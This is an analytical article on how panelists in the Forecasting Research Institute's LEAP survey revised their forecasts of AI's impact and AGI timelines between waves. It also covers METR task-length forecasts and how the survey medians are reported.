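However, a tiny revision can change someone's most likely level. If a panelist gives 36% to level 7 and 34% to level 8, then swaps the two numbers, their most likely level moves from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century, but their average rises by only 0.02. Some of the new support for level 8 may also have come from experts who previously favoured level 9 or 10. FRI's post can't rule this out, because it gives the totals before and after but not how many people moved between each pair of levels.

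A person's average level equals 5 plus their chance of level 6 or above, plus their chance of level 7 or above, and so on up to level 10. The experts' chance of level 8 or above rose by 0.07 and their chance of level 9 or above by 0.03, which together explain half of the 0.20 rise in the average. If the whole panel moved as the matched experts did, the rest came from a higher chance of level 10, lower chances of levels 5 and 6, or both.

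It would be useful to know which levels' probabilities changed. If each level means ten times the impact of the one below, the 11% chance of level 10 accounts for about four-fifths of the impact that experts expected in 2026. A change of a few percentage points at level 10 would then affect the expected impact more than any change at level 8. FRI collected a separate probability for each level in both waves, so it could publish the change in each one for the matched panelists.

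Changes in the question's wording don't seem to explain the shift in the averages. FRI describes the question as a repeat, the level names and examples in its 2026 post match those from 2025, and the deadline is still 2040. Weighting is harder to rule out because the post doesn't mention it. If FRI calculated new weights for the eighth wave, the averages could have changed a little even where the answers hadn't. Giving each matched panelist the same weight at both dates would remove that possibility.

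### Why did they change their minds?

FRI's post on the eighth wave reports panelists' revisions but not their reasons, though the 2025 rationales show what might have persuaded them. Many panelists with high forecasts argued that AI is unlike any earlier technology because it can help to improve itself, and that people were adopting it unusually quickly. Those with low forecasts mostly expected bottlenecks, such as shortages of energy, chips and production capacity. Several pointed out that earlier technologies had been slow to change everyday life, and one put the delay at about 25 years for computers.

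New models came out between the two surveys, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In January 2026, METR also revised its measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and the new version showed faster progress than the old one.

The timing fits these events having caused the rise, but it fits anything else that happened in the same eight to eleven months equally well. FRI published the first wave's results in November 2025. Superforecasters who read them would have learned that the experts expected a larger impact, and might have raised their own forecasts for that reason alone. This could explain why the superforecasters ended up so close to the experts' first average. Taking part in LEAP every month may also have changed some people's views.

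The evidence is mixed on whether the people most surprised by AI progress revised their forecasts the most. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026 more than AI experts had. Superforecasters made the largest revision, but the public made the smallest, which may be because they followed the news less closely. Todd's period also ends five months after the survey did, so some of the surprises came too late to affect the answers.

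When forecasters explain a revision, readers can learn whether it reflects new models, a reassessment of old evidence, or both. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will take over AI research, had estimated that METR's measure was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because new models had kept up the fast trend. They also cited METR's revised measurements and their own further analysis of old results.

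FRI could use answers it already has to test whether better models caused the rise. If they did, the rise should be largest among panelists who doubted in 2025 that AI would become capable enough. It should be smaller among those who worried about power stations and regulation, because a better model doesn't remove those obstacles. A similar rise in both groups would suggest another cause, such as a general change of mood.

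METR published its Mythos result three days before the eighth wave closed, so FRI could also compare how much forecasts had changed since 2025 among people who answered before the result and people who answered after it. Late respondents may differ from early ones, but measuring each person's change from their own first answer accounts for much of that difference. The test would work only if enough people had answered in the last few days.

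### Other repeats

The Forecasting Research Institute reports no further repeats in its posts on the ninth and tenth waves. The ninth wave covers AI's risks, and the tenth, which closed in July 2026, covers AI's benefits.

The scenario question, which FRI asked again in February 2026, is the closest thing to a second repeat. The experts' median for rapid progress by 2030 was the same as before. That isn't enough to conclude that they raised their expectations for 2040 but not for 2030. The wording may have changed, and the figures cover everyone who answered, so the original panelists' answers can't be separated out. The experts could also have changed their minds between February and April.

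### A forecast that METR can settle

The eighth wave also included questions that will have clear answers. One was what METR's record for task length at 80% success would be at the end of 2026, and another was when that record would reach eight hours.

| Group | Record at the end of 2026 | Year the record reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
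| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Nobody can mark a forecast of level 8 right or wrong, but the Mythos result had already exceeded some of these forecasts before the survey closed. It was six minutes above the public's median, and a record can't go down, so at least half the public's central forecasts for the end of the year were too low. In January 2027, FRI will be able to score everyone's end-of-year forecasts.

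Numerical forecasts also let readers check whether the predictions are consistent with each other. The record would have to double about every seven months to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, but only about every three years after that to reach eight hours by the end of 2030. The experts' medians therefore imply that progress would slow abruptly at the start of 2027. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling time of about 20 months after 2026, and the public's imply one of nearly eight years.

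The two medians may come from different people, so this doesn't prove that any one expert was inconsistent. An expert might also have expected longer tasks to be much harder for AI. But it looks as if many panelists answered the first question by extending the recent trend and the second by choosing a year that felt reasonable. At the doubling times Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated, the record would have gone from the Mythos result to eight hours by about November 2026. If FRI had shown panelists what their two answers implied about the pace of progress, some might have changed one of their answers.

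### When will the panel agree that AGI exists?

The title of FRI's post refers to updated AI timelines, but its question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) was new, so there are no earlier answers to compare. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while staying within FRI's cost limit. This test is demanding because a system that fell short in a single occupation would fail it. A footnote in the post makes it sound harder still by referring to "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work. The best person in a profession is much better than someone at the 90th percentile, so a reader who saw only the footnote would misunderstand what panelists forecast.

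The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. FRI then asked panelists to assume that this would happen and to say when. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

The post's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI but leaves out the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gave all the experts' median answers would see a 20% chance that it won't, and so only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. Their overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. The seven-year difference comes entirely from how the answers are reported, but it could easily look like a change of opinion if another survey asked for the date without the assumption.

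The same set of answers implies a chance of about 22% that the panel will agree by the end of 2040 that AGI exists. Experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI would by then rank at least as high as the Industrial Revolution. The first figure comes from medians and the second is an average, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many experts think AI could change the course of history while still being unable to do some office jobs.
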